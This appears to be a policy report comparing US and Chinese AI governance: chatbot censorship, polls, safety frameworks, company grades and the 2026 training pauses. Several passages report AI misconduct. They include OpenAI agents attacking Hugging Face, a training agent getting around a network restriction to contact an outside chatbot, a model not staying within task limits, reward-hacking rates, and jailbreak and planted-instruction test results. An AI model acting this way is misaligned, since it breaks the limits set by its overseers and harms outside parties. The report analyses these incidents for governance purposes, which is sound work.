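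Pan and Xu chose questions on subjects the government is known to control, so their refusal rates don't measure how often ordinary conversations run into censorship. But censorship can spread beyond those subjects. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because of a nearby inscription praising Mao.

### Training data or deliberate control

A chatbot may avoid discussing Tiananmen because the company trained or filtered it to do so, or because it learned from Chinese text that was already censored. Pan and Xu made two comparisons to see how much of this avoidance the second explanation could account for.

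They first asked the same questions in English. If censored Chinese text were the whole cause, a model should refuse much less often in English. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models.

They then looked separately at 30 of the questions that were less sensitive, meaning that a user could find the information on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine. On these, the gap between the two groups of models mostly closed. A model that was simply weaker, or designed for a different market, should have done badly on these questions too.

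The comparison of languages is limited as evidence, because a language model carries much of what it learns in one language over into others, so a gap in its Chinese training data could also show up in English. The refusals may be better evidence of censorship. A model with no training data about an event usually guesses, often wrongly, whereas a polite refusal is normally something its developer has trained it to give. DeepSeek's false answers (22%) could therefore come partly from missing data, while its refusals (36%) are harder to explain without a deliberate decision.

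ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, came out before the government's chatbot rules took effect in August 2023. That timing is consistent with the rules having caused the refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and its academic origins might also explain the difference. Pan and Xu say their study does not establish that regulation caused the pattern.

The regulator's own account is more useful as evidence of deliberate control. In 2025 the CAC ran a campaign against the misuse of AI. In a report quoted by Pan and Xu, it said that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable sources of data and tightened its rules for collecting text from the web, and that other companies, including 360, had improved the software that blocks politically sensitive material. The filing tests are further evidence, since a chatbot must refuse forbidden questions to pass them. There is therefore little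 doubt that deliberate control exists, though nobody has measured how much of the gap it accounts for. The BaiChuan example also shows that deliberate control is hard to separate from the effects of training data, since a company that cleans its data to satisfy a regulator is exercising control through that data.

Chinese state media also has some influence on American models through their training data. Fortune (2026) describes a *Nature* paper in which researchers looked for Chinese state media in CulturaX, an open collection of text for training language models. Several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media, at rates between 3% and nearly 10%. Anthropic and OpenAI presumably did not intend this. OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026) makes the stronger claim that leading US models often refuse to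 criticise Xi while readily criticising democratic leaders, but it is an AI-written summary, so the claim needs to be verified. Pan and Xu found hardly any refusals by American models, but they mostly asked for information, and a model might well explain who Xi is but decline to mock him.

The controls can also remain in a model when it is used outside China. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) found that some Chinese models still gave answers that were politically correct by Chinese standards after Japanese companies had retrained them. Wang describes a local-language chatbot in Uganda, built on Alibaba's Qwen-3, that repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. Even with access to the weights, some firms tried and failed to remove the bias from a DeepSeek model, and others did not try.

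These audits cover a small part of the market. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had completed the filing, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia. Pan and Xu tested four Chinese models, three of them from 2023, through the programming interface that developers use. Consumer apps can be stricter. When the researchers tried Ernie Bot by hand, certain questions made it suggest a new topic and erase the whole conversation. The researchers did not set out to ask about AI policy, so their results show that companies control political content in general but leave open what a Chinese chatbot would say about the government's plans for AI.

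### Criticising AI in China

The clearest case of a penalty involves Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In 2019 she criticised a plan to use facial recognition in the city's subway. Later she warned that mass data collection and a proposed national internet ID would greatly increase the state's control over people's lives. According to Wang, officials quickly deleted her posts and suspended her social media account, and state media attacked her. The ID system came into use in July 2025 and is officially voluntary.

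Lao only made arguments and, as far as Wang's account shows, did not ask anyone to protest. Her treatment therefore counts against the theory that censors care only about collective action. A defender of the theory could reply that people might rally around a well-known professor with a large audience. That is possible, but stretching the theory to cover such cases would make it very hard to disprove.

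Her case is an imperfect example of censorship of AI criticism, though, because she was objecting to state surveillance, which was a dangerous subject in China long before chatbots. The same caveat applies to the case of a man who dressed as a surveillance camera at a Halloween parade in Shanghai in 2023. Police questioned him in the street, and the public never learned what happened to him. The next year, the city confined the festivities to set places and warned participants in advance.

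Wang also lists articles on AI that censors removed. Some urged the government to allow foreign AI tools, and some asked whether China was becoming an "AI island", cut off from the rest of the world. Others warned that heavy use of AI in the creative industries would lower the quality of the work. The first two kinds are hard to separate from criticism of the censors, which was one of the two subjects that censors always removed in 2011. Chinese users can't easily reach ChatGPT because the government blocks it, so an article about an AI island is also about the Great Firewall.

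The articles about creative work are more interesting, because they criticise AI for what it does and have no obvious connection with the firewall or the police. If censors routinely remove such articles, they are protecting the government's AI programme itself. Wang does not say how many disappeared, or whether similar ones stayed up, and a few deletions could come from one nervous editor at one platform. She is also an advocate with a firm view of the Chinese government, so an independent count would make her examples more convincing.

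People are clearly allowed to criticize job losses and fraud, especially when they present the problem as a matter of responsible governance. A Chinese court recently ruled that a company could not lawfully dismiss a worker on the grounds that AI had taken over his job, and the public widely discussed the decision as a balance between innovation and protecting workers.

Chinese experts can even warn of catastrophe. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua and one of the most respected in the country, has signed joint statements with Western scientists warning that people could lose control of advanced AI. Official documents such as the AI Safety Governance Framework discuss the same risk. It is apparently safer in China to say that AI might escape human control than to say that the police use it too much. This makes sense if censors worry more about threats to the Party than about pessimism.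 Warnings about loss of control usually end with a request for more regulation, which the government is willing to provide.

As Wang argues, organised pressure from independent groups is mostly missing. The government still acts on some concerns without waiting for a campaign. For example, it restricted chatbots that encourage emotional dependence.

Company leaders are careful too. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek rarely gives interviews. When journalists ask Wang Xingxing, who runs the robot maker Unitree, why he builds humanoid robots, his standard answer is that it makes money. Yaqiu Wang quotes the technology analyst Afra Wang as saying, "The companies build. The state then decides what it has been built for."

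### The argument in the United States

Americans have gone to court over the same harm that Chinese regulators dealt with by decree. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself, claiming that he had become dependent on one of its characters. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of the case. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 that November and settled with Garcia and other families in January 2026. Another couple sued OpenAI in August 2025 over their son's suicide. These parents could force a company to respond without first convincing an official that chatbots were a problem. But the first settlement came well over a year after the first lawsuit, and a settlement sets no rule for other companies.

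Local campaigns against data centres have had quicker results. Residents object to the electricity and water the buildings use, and they can put pressure on a town council much more easily than on Congress. In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large project after crowded public meetings, although the developer then looked for a way to build it outside the city. Such campaigns are close to what Chinese censors try hardest to prevent, because they depend on strangers finding each other online and then gathering in person. But Wang notes that some activism against AI has turned violent, and that police agencies have warned of "anti-tech extremism".

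Criticism comes from inside the American companies as well. In July 2026 employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In September Amodei followed with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. He was telling the public that his own industry was moving too fast while Trump was rejecting new limits on it, though a sceptic could say that a leading company has something to gain if everybody slows down together. No Chinese founder has made a similar criticism of the AI+ plan.

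Speech about AI still carries risks in the United States. One federal judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, although an appeals court disagreed about the motive. Officials also control some of the facts that critics need. For example, they had CAISI pause the publication of its evaluations. But American critics who lose one outlet usually have another. To silence the Tucson campaign, a government would have had to deal with the residents, the newspapers, the council and the courts separately.

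### What people tell pollsters

For the survey that Wang starts from, KPMG and researchers at the University of Melbourne questioned about 48,000 people in 47 countries, roughly 1,000 in each, between November 2024 and January 2025. They used online panels, which are groups of people who have signed up to answer surveys. In China, 69% said that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, compared with 35% in the United States. Respondents could also say that the two were about equal, so the other 65% of Americans do not necessarily think AI does more harm than good.

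The public relations firm Edelman found a similar gap in a newer poll, reporting in November 2025 that 87% of its Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans. KPMG's question was different, so the two polls can't show whether the gap has grown, but their similar results make it unlikely that KPMG's finding was an accident of wording or of one unusual sample.

But both polls could share the same faults. Online panels reach city dwellers and educated people more easily, which matters more in China than in the United States. Both firms also asked people directly, and the Chinese government has made its approval of AI very clear, so anyone who believed officials might see the answers had a reason to express approval too.

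### How a list experiment works

Researchers can partly get around this fear by letting people answer without revealing what they think. In a list experiment, they randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees three harmless statements, such as "I consider myself a sports fan", and each person says how many are true, but not which. The other group sees the same three statements and a sensitive one, such as "I support Comrade Xi Jinping's leadership". Nobody can tell from the answer "two" whether a particular person supports Xi.

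Because the groups are random, they should agree with the harmless statements equally often. Any difference between their averages must come from the extra statement. Here is an example with invented numbers:

- 1,000 people see three statements and agree with 1.40 of them on average.
- Another 1,000 see four statements and agree with 2.10 on average.
- The difference is 2.10 − 1.40 = 0.70, so about 70% agree with the sensitive statement.
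- If 94% agree when an interviewer asks directly, then direct questioning has exaggerated support by 94 − 70 = 24 percentage points.

This privacy makes the estimate less precise. If people's answers typically differ from the average by about 0.9 statements, the 70% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, compared with about one point if all 2,000 people were asked directly. A list experiment also doesn't hide everyone's answer. A person who agrees with all four statements reveals that he agrees with the sensitive one, and a person who agrees with none reveals that he doesn't. Researchers try to avoid this by picking harmless statements so that few people will agree with all of them or none of them.

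### Concealed opposition in China

Carter, Carter and Schick used this method in two online surveys of about 2,000 people each, in June and November 2020. They matched their samples to the Chinese census on age, gender, income and province, and asked about the same subjects directly and through lists.

| Statement | Agree when asked directly (June) | Agree according to the lists |
|---|---|---|
| I support Xi's leadership | 94% | 65% to 70% |
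| The government works for the people | 91% | About 65% |
| China's system of government is best | 86% | Just over 50% |

On average, direct questions exaggerated support by somewhat more than 25 percentage points. They also understated the fear of protesting. Only 8% of those who would not protest said, when asked for their reason, that they were afraid of the consequences, but the lists suggested that nearly 40% of all respondents stayed away from protests out of fear.

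Other researchers have reached different numbers with the same technique. The estimates collected in Hickel's *Support for government in China* range from 62% to 77% for support for or trust in the national leadership or government. One early study found that people exaggerated their support by only about four points, but it asked its questions face to face, and interviewers have reported that some people count the statements on their fingers, which can reveal the ones they agree with. Carter, Carter and Schick think even their own figures may be too high, since some respondents probably still worried about surveillance. The experiments show that a good deal of opposition is hidden, but on nearly all these estimates a majority still supports the government.

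### What this means for the AI figures

These experiments measured opinions of the Party and its leader, and people may feel much freer to criticise a chatbot than to criticise Xi. Even if Chinese respondents exaggerated their approval of AI as much as their approval of the government, by 25 to 29 points, that would not explain all of the 34-point gap in KPMG's figures. True approval would be between 40% and 44%, still above the American 35%, though not by much. To close the gap, people would have to hide their doubts about AI more than their doubts about the Party, which seems unlikely given how openly they discuss job losses.

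There is also some evidence that the enthusiasm is real. In the KPMG study, people in developing economies were generally more positive about AI than people in rich countries. This was true even in India and Nigeria, where newspapers criticise the government far more freely than in China. Rapid economic growth and cheap, useful apps may both lead people to expect good things from new technology.

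Besides making people afraid to answer honestly, censorship could change what they believe. A woman in Chengdu might sincerely say that AI's benefits outweigh its risks because censors removed the articles that would have given her doubts. A list experiment can't detect this, since she has nothing to hide. To measure it, a researcher would have to show some respondents the missing arguments and see whether they changed their minds, ideally in both countries. Americans hear a great deal about lawsuits and lost jobs, and their 35% might also change if they heard more about what AI does well.

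A list experiment that included the statement "AI does more good than harm" would at least address respondents' fear of answering candidly. Until someone runs one, the 69% is best read as the share of Chinese respondents willing to tell a survey company that they approve of AI. American negotiators should be careful about treating that figure as public consent to whatever Beijing proposes, but they would be just as wrong to assume that most Chinese people secretly want AI to slow down.

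## How companies in each country handle safety

An agreement on testing models or reporting accidents would leave most of the work to companies, because they train the models and are usually the first to see something go wrong. Several American developers have written documents, often called frontier safety frameworks, that list the risks they test for, set thresholds, and describe what should happen when a model reaches one. The nearest Chinese equivalent comes from a state-backed laboratory.

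### A Chinese and an American framework

The Shanghai AI Laboratory published its framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety. The framework covers four kinds of risk, according to the project's page, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. Misuse and loss of control also appear in American frameworks. Accidents are failures in places like power grids, where one mistake by an operator or a model can set off many others. Systemic risks come from AI spreading through a society whose institutions haven't adjusted to it, even if no single model is dangerous.

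Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers a narrower list of risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and AI that speeds up AI research to a dangerous degree. Its September 2025 revision also covers models that might resist their operators' attempts to direct them or shut them down (Google DeepMind, 2025).

The Shanghai framework sets two thresholds for each risk: a yellow line that serves as an early warning and a red line that marks unacceptable risk. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it with routine monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger protections and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development or deployment. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied these lines to models from both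 countries. The assessment depends on where people use a model, who or what might cause the harm, and what the model can do.

The researchers found no model in the red zone in 2025. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most did for persuasion. They could not rule out that most models were also in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the tests in February for five risks, including self-replication and strategic deception.

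Google calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Each describes an ability, such as giving substantial help to someone building a weapon, that could lead to severe harm without protections. When a model reaches one, staff have to make a documented case that the protections are good enough before Google releases it. In April 2026 Google added "tracked" levels, which cover less extreme risks and work somewhat like the Shanghai yellow lines.

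| | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Misuse, loss of control, accidents, systemic risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misaligned models |
| Thresholds | Yellow and red lines | Tracked and critical capability levels |
| At the upper threshold | Suspend development or deployment | Add protections and review the case for release |
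| Who can stop a release | The public summary names nobody | Internal reviewers, with unclear independence from executives |
| What it publishes | The framework, and test results for many developers' models | The framework, and reports on its own models |

The last two rows matter most for an agreement. The Shanghai laboratory can follow the framework for its own models, but Alibaba or DeepSeek can ignore a bad result. Google's framework applies to products that a very large number of people use, but Google both writes and interprets it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from an American non-profit, criticizes Google because outsiders can't tell which body inside the company could halt a release against its executives' wishes. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders can overrule it.

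Measures issued in April 2026 require Chinese companies to set up their own AI ethics committees to review projects, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. These committees could in principle reject dangerous projects. Much of the detail was still to come, including how closely the reviews would examine the risks that the Shanghai laboratory tests for.

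### What Chinese companies have promised

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. They promised to have testers attack their models to find severe threats, to be open about what the models can and can't do, and to build internal structures for safety. According to a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think-tank, the wording closely follows the commitments that companies from several countries made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

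There is little evidence that the companies have kept these promises. Companies that signed the Seoul version promised to publish a safety framework. In 2025 AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that compliance was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their commitments. When Chinese companies restated and slightly expanded the domestic commitments at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, DeepSeek, which had signed the earlier version, was not on the list. It may not have withdrawn on principle, but its absence shows how little its signature bound it. By early 2026 thirteen companies had signed another set of commitments, on the safety of AI agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

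*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published safety frameworks. The list includes Naver from South Korea and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese developers. METR compiled it before the 2026 revisions, but the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek last summer.

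The record has improved a little since then. The autumn editions of Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* cover a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's curbs on using its Kimi models for cyberattacks, and DeepSeek's work against reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. A staged release is especially useful for an open-weight model because the developer can't withdraw the weights after publishing them.

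Work that a company announces as "safety" may mainly serve other purposes. ByteDance formed a top-level department for AI data and safety in August 2026. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) says the department grew out of the company's global data team. Its work includes finding data, generating it artificially, cleaning it and checking its quality. These tasks mainly improve the model. They can also make it safer, but the article describes nothing like a test for dangerous capabilities.

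### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute has graded the leading companies several times, most recently in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas up to 3 June, using public documents, press reports, outside benchmarks and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

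| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Grade for current harms | Grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 2.67 | 2.66 | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI (US) | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind (US) | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C+ |
| Meta (US) | 1.10 | 1.32 | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai (China) | 1.12 | 0.88 | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.98 | 0.87 | C- | F |
| xAI (US) | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | D- |
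| DeepSeek (China) | 1.02 | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral (France) | Not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). All three Chinese companies' scores fell between the two editions, and DeepSeek's fell furthest. Small changes in score mean little, because the institute added two indicators and a new expert joined the panel. DeepSeek also released its V4 model after the institute had chosen which companies to include.

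Companies score higher on the index when they publish more information. The institute admits that it can't easily tell a company with poor safety from one that discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are true. Several indicators measure disclosure directly, including whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Z.ai was the only Chinese company that did. Other indicators measure whether a company signed up to a G7 reporting process or the EU's code of practice, which Chinese companies have less reason to join. The institute tried to correct for this by giving its panel of seven experts an explanation of Chinese regulation, and one of the experts, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing.

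The grades suggest that disclosure explains part of the gap. "Current harms" relies more than the other areas on what outsiders can measure, such as a model's scores on safety benchmarks. Z.ai and Alibaba got a C- there, one step below OpenAI and Google and well above Meta and xAI. In risk assessment, where the panel looks for published tests of dangerous capabilities, all three Chinese companies failed. They may have run such tests without publishing them, or not run them at all.

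But an agreement can't treat those two possibilities as equal to a published result. If a company won't show its tests to anyone, the other government has no more reason to rely on them than the panel had. So the index is a fairly good measure of how much a foreign partner could check today, though a doubtful one of how dangerous each company's models are.

### Tests by the rival and by neighbours

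Outside tests get around some of this, because a tester can examine a model without the developer's help. The best-known American test of Chinese models is CAISI's September 2025 comparison of three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also tested whether models acting as agents would follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to do so than agents running on the American models.

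CAISI belongs to a rival government, and the US commerce secretary used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. The evaluation also counted how often the models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives, which is reasonable to measure but has little to do with cyberattacks. The models are now more than a year old, and since officials told CAISI to pause its publications, the public has had less chance to see whether newer ones do better.

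Chinese test results offer a check on whether CAISI was merely being partisan. Concordia AI's monitoring platform tests models from both countries for risks in cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Its risk index combines a model's dangerous abilities with the strength of its safeguards, so a very capable model can still score as low-risk if it reliably refuses harmful requests. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk throughout the year it covers. Risk scores for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax rose sharply and then improved. The highest score recorded in each field still went up over the year, by 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control.

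CAICT, the think-tank under the industry ministry, has been fairly critical of Chinese models too. In July 2025 it released results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", according to ChinAI, a newsletter of translations about Chinese AI. As a state-linked Chinese tester, CAICT had no obvious motive to embarrass these companies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that most coding models CAICT tested lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

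The Chinese results make it hard to dismiss CAISI's basic finding as propaganda, though they don't confirm its exact numbers. They also don't show that a model is less secure because it is Chinese, since most of the Chinese models in these comparisons have open weights and most of the American ones don't.

A newer American test helps separate the effect of a model's country of origin from the effect of open weights. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker covering 17 benchmarks, summarised in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. In the test of hidden malicious instructions, an open-weight model from the American company Nvidia did worst, with attackers compromising it 94.3% of the time. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, at 2.3%. On reward hacking, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places, and open models from Nvidia,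 Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. But Google's closed Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of cases, so keeping weights private doesn't guarantee safety either.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, although it developed some of its benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's own models did poorly, which is some reassurance that the collaboration didn't bias the results. If the negotiators agreed on a minimum security standard for releasing open-weight models, it would probably affect more Chinese companies than US ones, but it would also apply to Nvidia.

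### Compliance and the network of evaluators

Graylin and Triolo came away from the July conference in Shanghai with different impressions of Chinese safety work, partly because Graylin wrote about companies and regulators and Triolo about the institutes. Graylin and colleagues report that the leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a regulatory requirement and seldom as a research subject of their own. The labs already find the rules burdensome and hardly plan for loss of control. Several people told Graylin that American chip controls make this worse, since a lab short of computing power will cut back on testing. That is probably partly true, but the argument also serves companies that want more chips.

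Triolo was more impressed by the institutes. He describes a rough division of labour in which Shanghai builds the tools and Beijing works out which risks to test for. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's OpenCompass system covers hundreds of benchmarks and lets researchers compare successive generations of models. In Beijing, Tsinghua University works on international testing standards, and Yi Zeng's institute has a benchmark that includes catastrophic risks. Triolo thinks China was assembling a network, so foreigners who kept asking where its AI safety institute was were asking the wrong question.

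Both can be right because nothing yet forces the companies to use what the network produces. A Chinese lab that sees safety as compliance will run the tests the filing system requires, which focus on content. An institute can build an excellent test for self-replication, but the lab has no reason to delay a product over the result. Triolo himself notes that the Shanghai laboratory is a developer and a commercial operation that could also judge its competitors. Alibaba might therefore reasonably hesitate to give it an unreleased model.

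The network also has limited power because experts helped start it, and although they can form an association without a government order, they can't give themselves the right to inspect companies. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces CnAISDA to prominent experts who wanted China to have a place in international discussions of frontier risk.

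The institutes' concerns appear to be reaching official testers. Leading research labs helped write Framework 2.0, according to a later commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and TC260 issued a third version in September 2026. In February, CAICT expanded its safety benchmark to cover deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. A few months earlier, it had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. CAICT's tests are voluntary for companies, so the new questions matter less than they would in the filing system.

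Chinese companies' safety work goes somewhat beyond compliance. The Future of Life Institute's panel found that Alibaba disclosed more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and that Z.ai had built some safety research into its products without waiting for a rule. But the panel also thought both companies' grades mostly reflected Chinese regulation, and it called their reliance on government guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for very advanced AI.

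Concordia AI's monitoring suggests a more specific version of Graylin's argument. Its May 2026 report found that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The monitoring covers models from several countries, so the stagnation isn't unique to China. Still, it fits Graylin's advice that Chinese authorities are likely to be more receptive to joint work against criminals and terrorists than to proposals about runaway AI. Better evidence would be a Chinese company delaying a model because an outside institute found a frontier risk in it.

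### The pauses of 2026

American companies held back models and training in 2026, mostly without a legal order. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

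OpenAI went further after 20 September, when an agent in training got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported that month. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks in internal tests, Reuters reported. By early December OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi's weekly blog post *AI #197* called the latest frontier model.

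These pauses are good evidence that a company can stop expensive work quickly when its leaders want to. An agreement to halt training after an accident would depend on companies being able to do this. The pauses also weaken the view that commercial pressure makes any pause impossible.

But the companies decided what to stop, for how long, and what would count as fixed. OpenAI promised to resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and outsiders could not check whether that confidence was justified. The companies also acted after something had gone wrong. Pausing when a test predicts trouble would be harder, because managers would have to give up time and money over a harm nobody had yet seen.

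Government requests, as well as companies' own decisions, affected model releases in 2026. OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government asked it to, so that officials could assess the model. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) compares the request to the earlier restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5. It can be hard to tell from outside whether a company chose to delay a model or did so under pressure, including when a Chinese company quietly holds one back.

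### The pledge Anthropic took back

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included the industry's best-known promise to pause development if a company's models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

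There is a serious argument for the change. If the most careful developer stops while others carry on, less careful developers will build the frontier models, and the pause may make everyone less safe. But almost any company can make this argument at almost any time, since leads are short and each company judges its own lead. A pause that depends on competitors is also least likely to happen during a close race, when it would be most valuable.

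The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

Anthropic paused some of its work six months after it gave up the promise. Its written policy was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour, though this time the company was more cautious than the policy required. A foreign government can't rely on such caution, because managers who have no obligation to pause can choose not to.

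The revised policy puts more weight on published risk reports, and the August 2026 report shows how much still depends on the company's own judgment. Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a doubling of the pace of progress compared with the time before AI helped. The technology news site SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic concluded it had not reached this threshold but was less confident than before. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, but no outsider can measure the pace of progress inside the company without access to its staff and records.

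Some of that access may be coming. OpenAI has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company in some form. The White House's Super Intelligence Force also gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). An auditor could at least report that a company had crossed its own threshold and carried on. The company still chooses and presumably pays the auditor, so the value of the audit depends heavily on whether anyone else sees the findings.

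Anthropic and OpenAI have said they support having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute found that this support was conditional on several well-funded companies, in China as well as the United States, stopping at the same time and on the same verifiable terms. No company offered to stop first, and none had settled what would start the pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

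## Whether promises between the two governments can be believed

Only the two governments could arrange the simultaneous pause that American labs say they would support, and each would have to believe the other's promise. A promise can fail because a leader never intended to keep it, or because the leader meant it but couldn't get people at home to carry it out. Political scientists have studied both problems since the 1980s, mostly in trade deals and military crises.

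### Bargaining at two tables

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international negotiation as a game that each leader plays at two tables. The leader faces foreign counterparts at one table and, at the other, anyone at home whose cooperation the leader needs, including legislators, government agencies and companies. Putnam calls the domestic step ratification, a term that covers more than votes. For example, Japan's armed forces had a special say over a naval treaty in 1930, and a trade union can defeat an austerity deal by refusing to cooperate. For an AI agreement, the American domestic table would include Congress and the big developers, and the Chinese one would include the CAC and the security ministries.

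A negotiator's win-set is the set of all agreements that their own side would accept if the only alternative were no agreement. Suppose two governments are discussing how many days a developer must give outside testers to test a frontier model before releasing it. Government A prefers a short period and Government B a long one.

| Situation | A's side accepts | B's side accepts | Possible deals | Halfway point |
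|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 to 60 days | 20 to 100 days | 20 to 60 days | 40 days |
| A's companies win over its legislature | 0 to 30 days | 20 to 100 days | 20 to 30 days | 25 days |
| Opponents of testing gain a veto in A | 0 to 10 days | 20 to 100 days | None | None |

In the second row, A's negotiator has less freedom than before and gets a better deal, because he can truthfully tell B that anything over 30 days would fail at home. In the third row he has so little freedom that the talks collapse. (The theory gives only the range of possible deals. Splitting the difference is an extra assumption.)

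A small win-set also makes it more likely that a negotiator will promise something in good faith and then fail to deliver it. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, as opposed to voluntary defection, in which a government breaks its promise because it benefits from doing so. In the 1960s, for example, American trade negotiators agreed to abolish an import valuation method that other countries disliked, but Congress refused. A later trade law guaranteed new trade deals a yes-or-no vote in Congress, partly to reassure other countries.

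Doubt about whether a government can deliver lowers the value of a deal even before any promise is broken. Suppose a deal is worth 10 points to government B if government A delivers, and nothing if it doesn't. If B sees a 40% chance that A can't deliver, the deal is worth only 6 points to B on average, and B will ask for more in return. B also has a reason to exaggerate its doubts.

Putnam thought the American separation of powers strengthens US negotiators, who can say the Senate would reject a deal, but also makes other countries warier of dealing with them. Diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship have less of this leverage, because they can't very convincingly say that people at home would never accept a concession.

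### When division helps

If Wang is right that Beijing comes to the talks more united than Washington, Putnam's theory implies that China should find it easier to keep its promises but harder to resist pressure for concessions. The theory does not imply that a united government will reach an agreement more easily.

His own example shows how a divided group can accept more deals than a united one. Suppose 100 people have to approve either an agreement on testing or an agreement on reporting accidents. Of these, 45 want testing but prefer no agreement to reporting, and another 45 want reporting but prefer no agreement to testing. The last 10 like reporting best but prefer testing to no agreement. In a simple vote against no agreement, either deal would win with 55 votes. Now suppose that 90 people want testing but prefer no agreement to reporting, while the same 10 remain. Testing would get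 all 100 votes and reporting only 10, so the group could approve only testing.

Division within governments can also help, because each government may find allies on the other side. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus, Japan promised to aim for faster growth, and President Jimmy Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices. Putnam found that a powerful minority in each government already wanted what foreigners demanded. The German chancellor pretended to be reluctant until the end, and American officials sometimes asked foreign colleagues to push them harder. The Germans and Japanese enacted their parts more than six months before Carter acted, which gave him an obvious chance to cheat, but he kept his promise.

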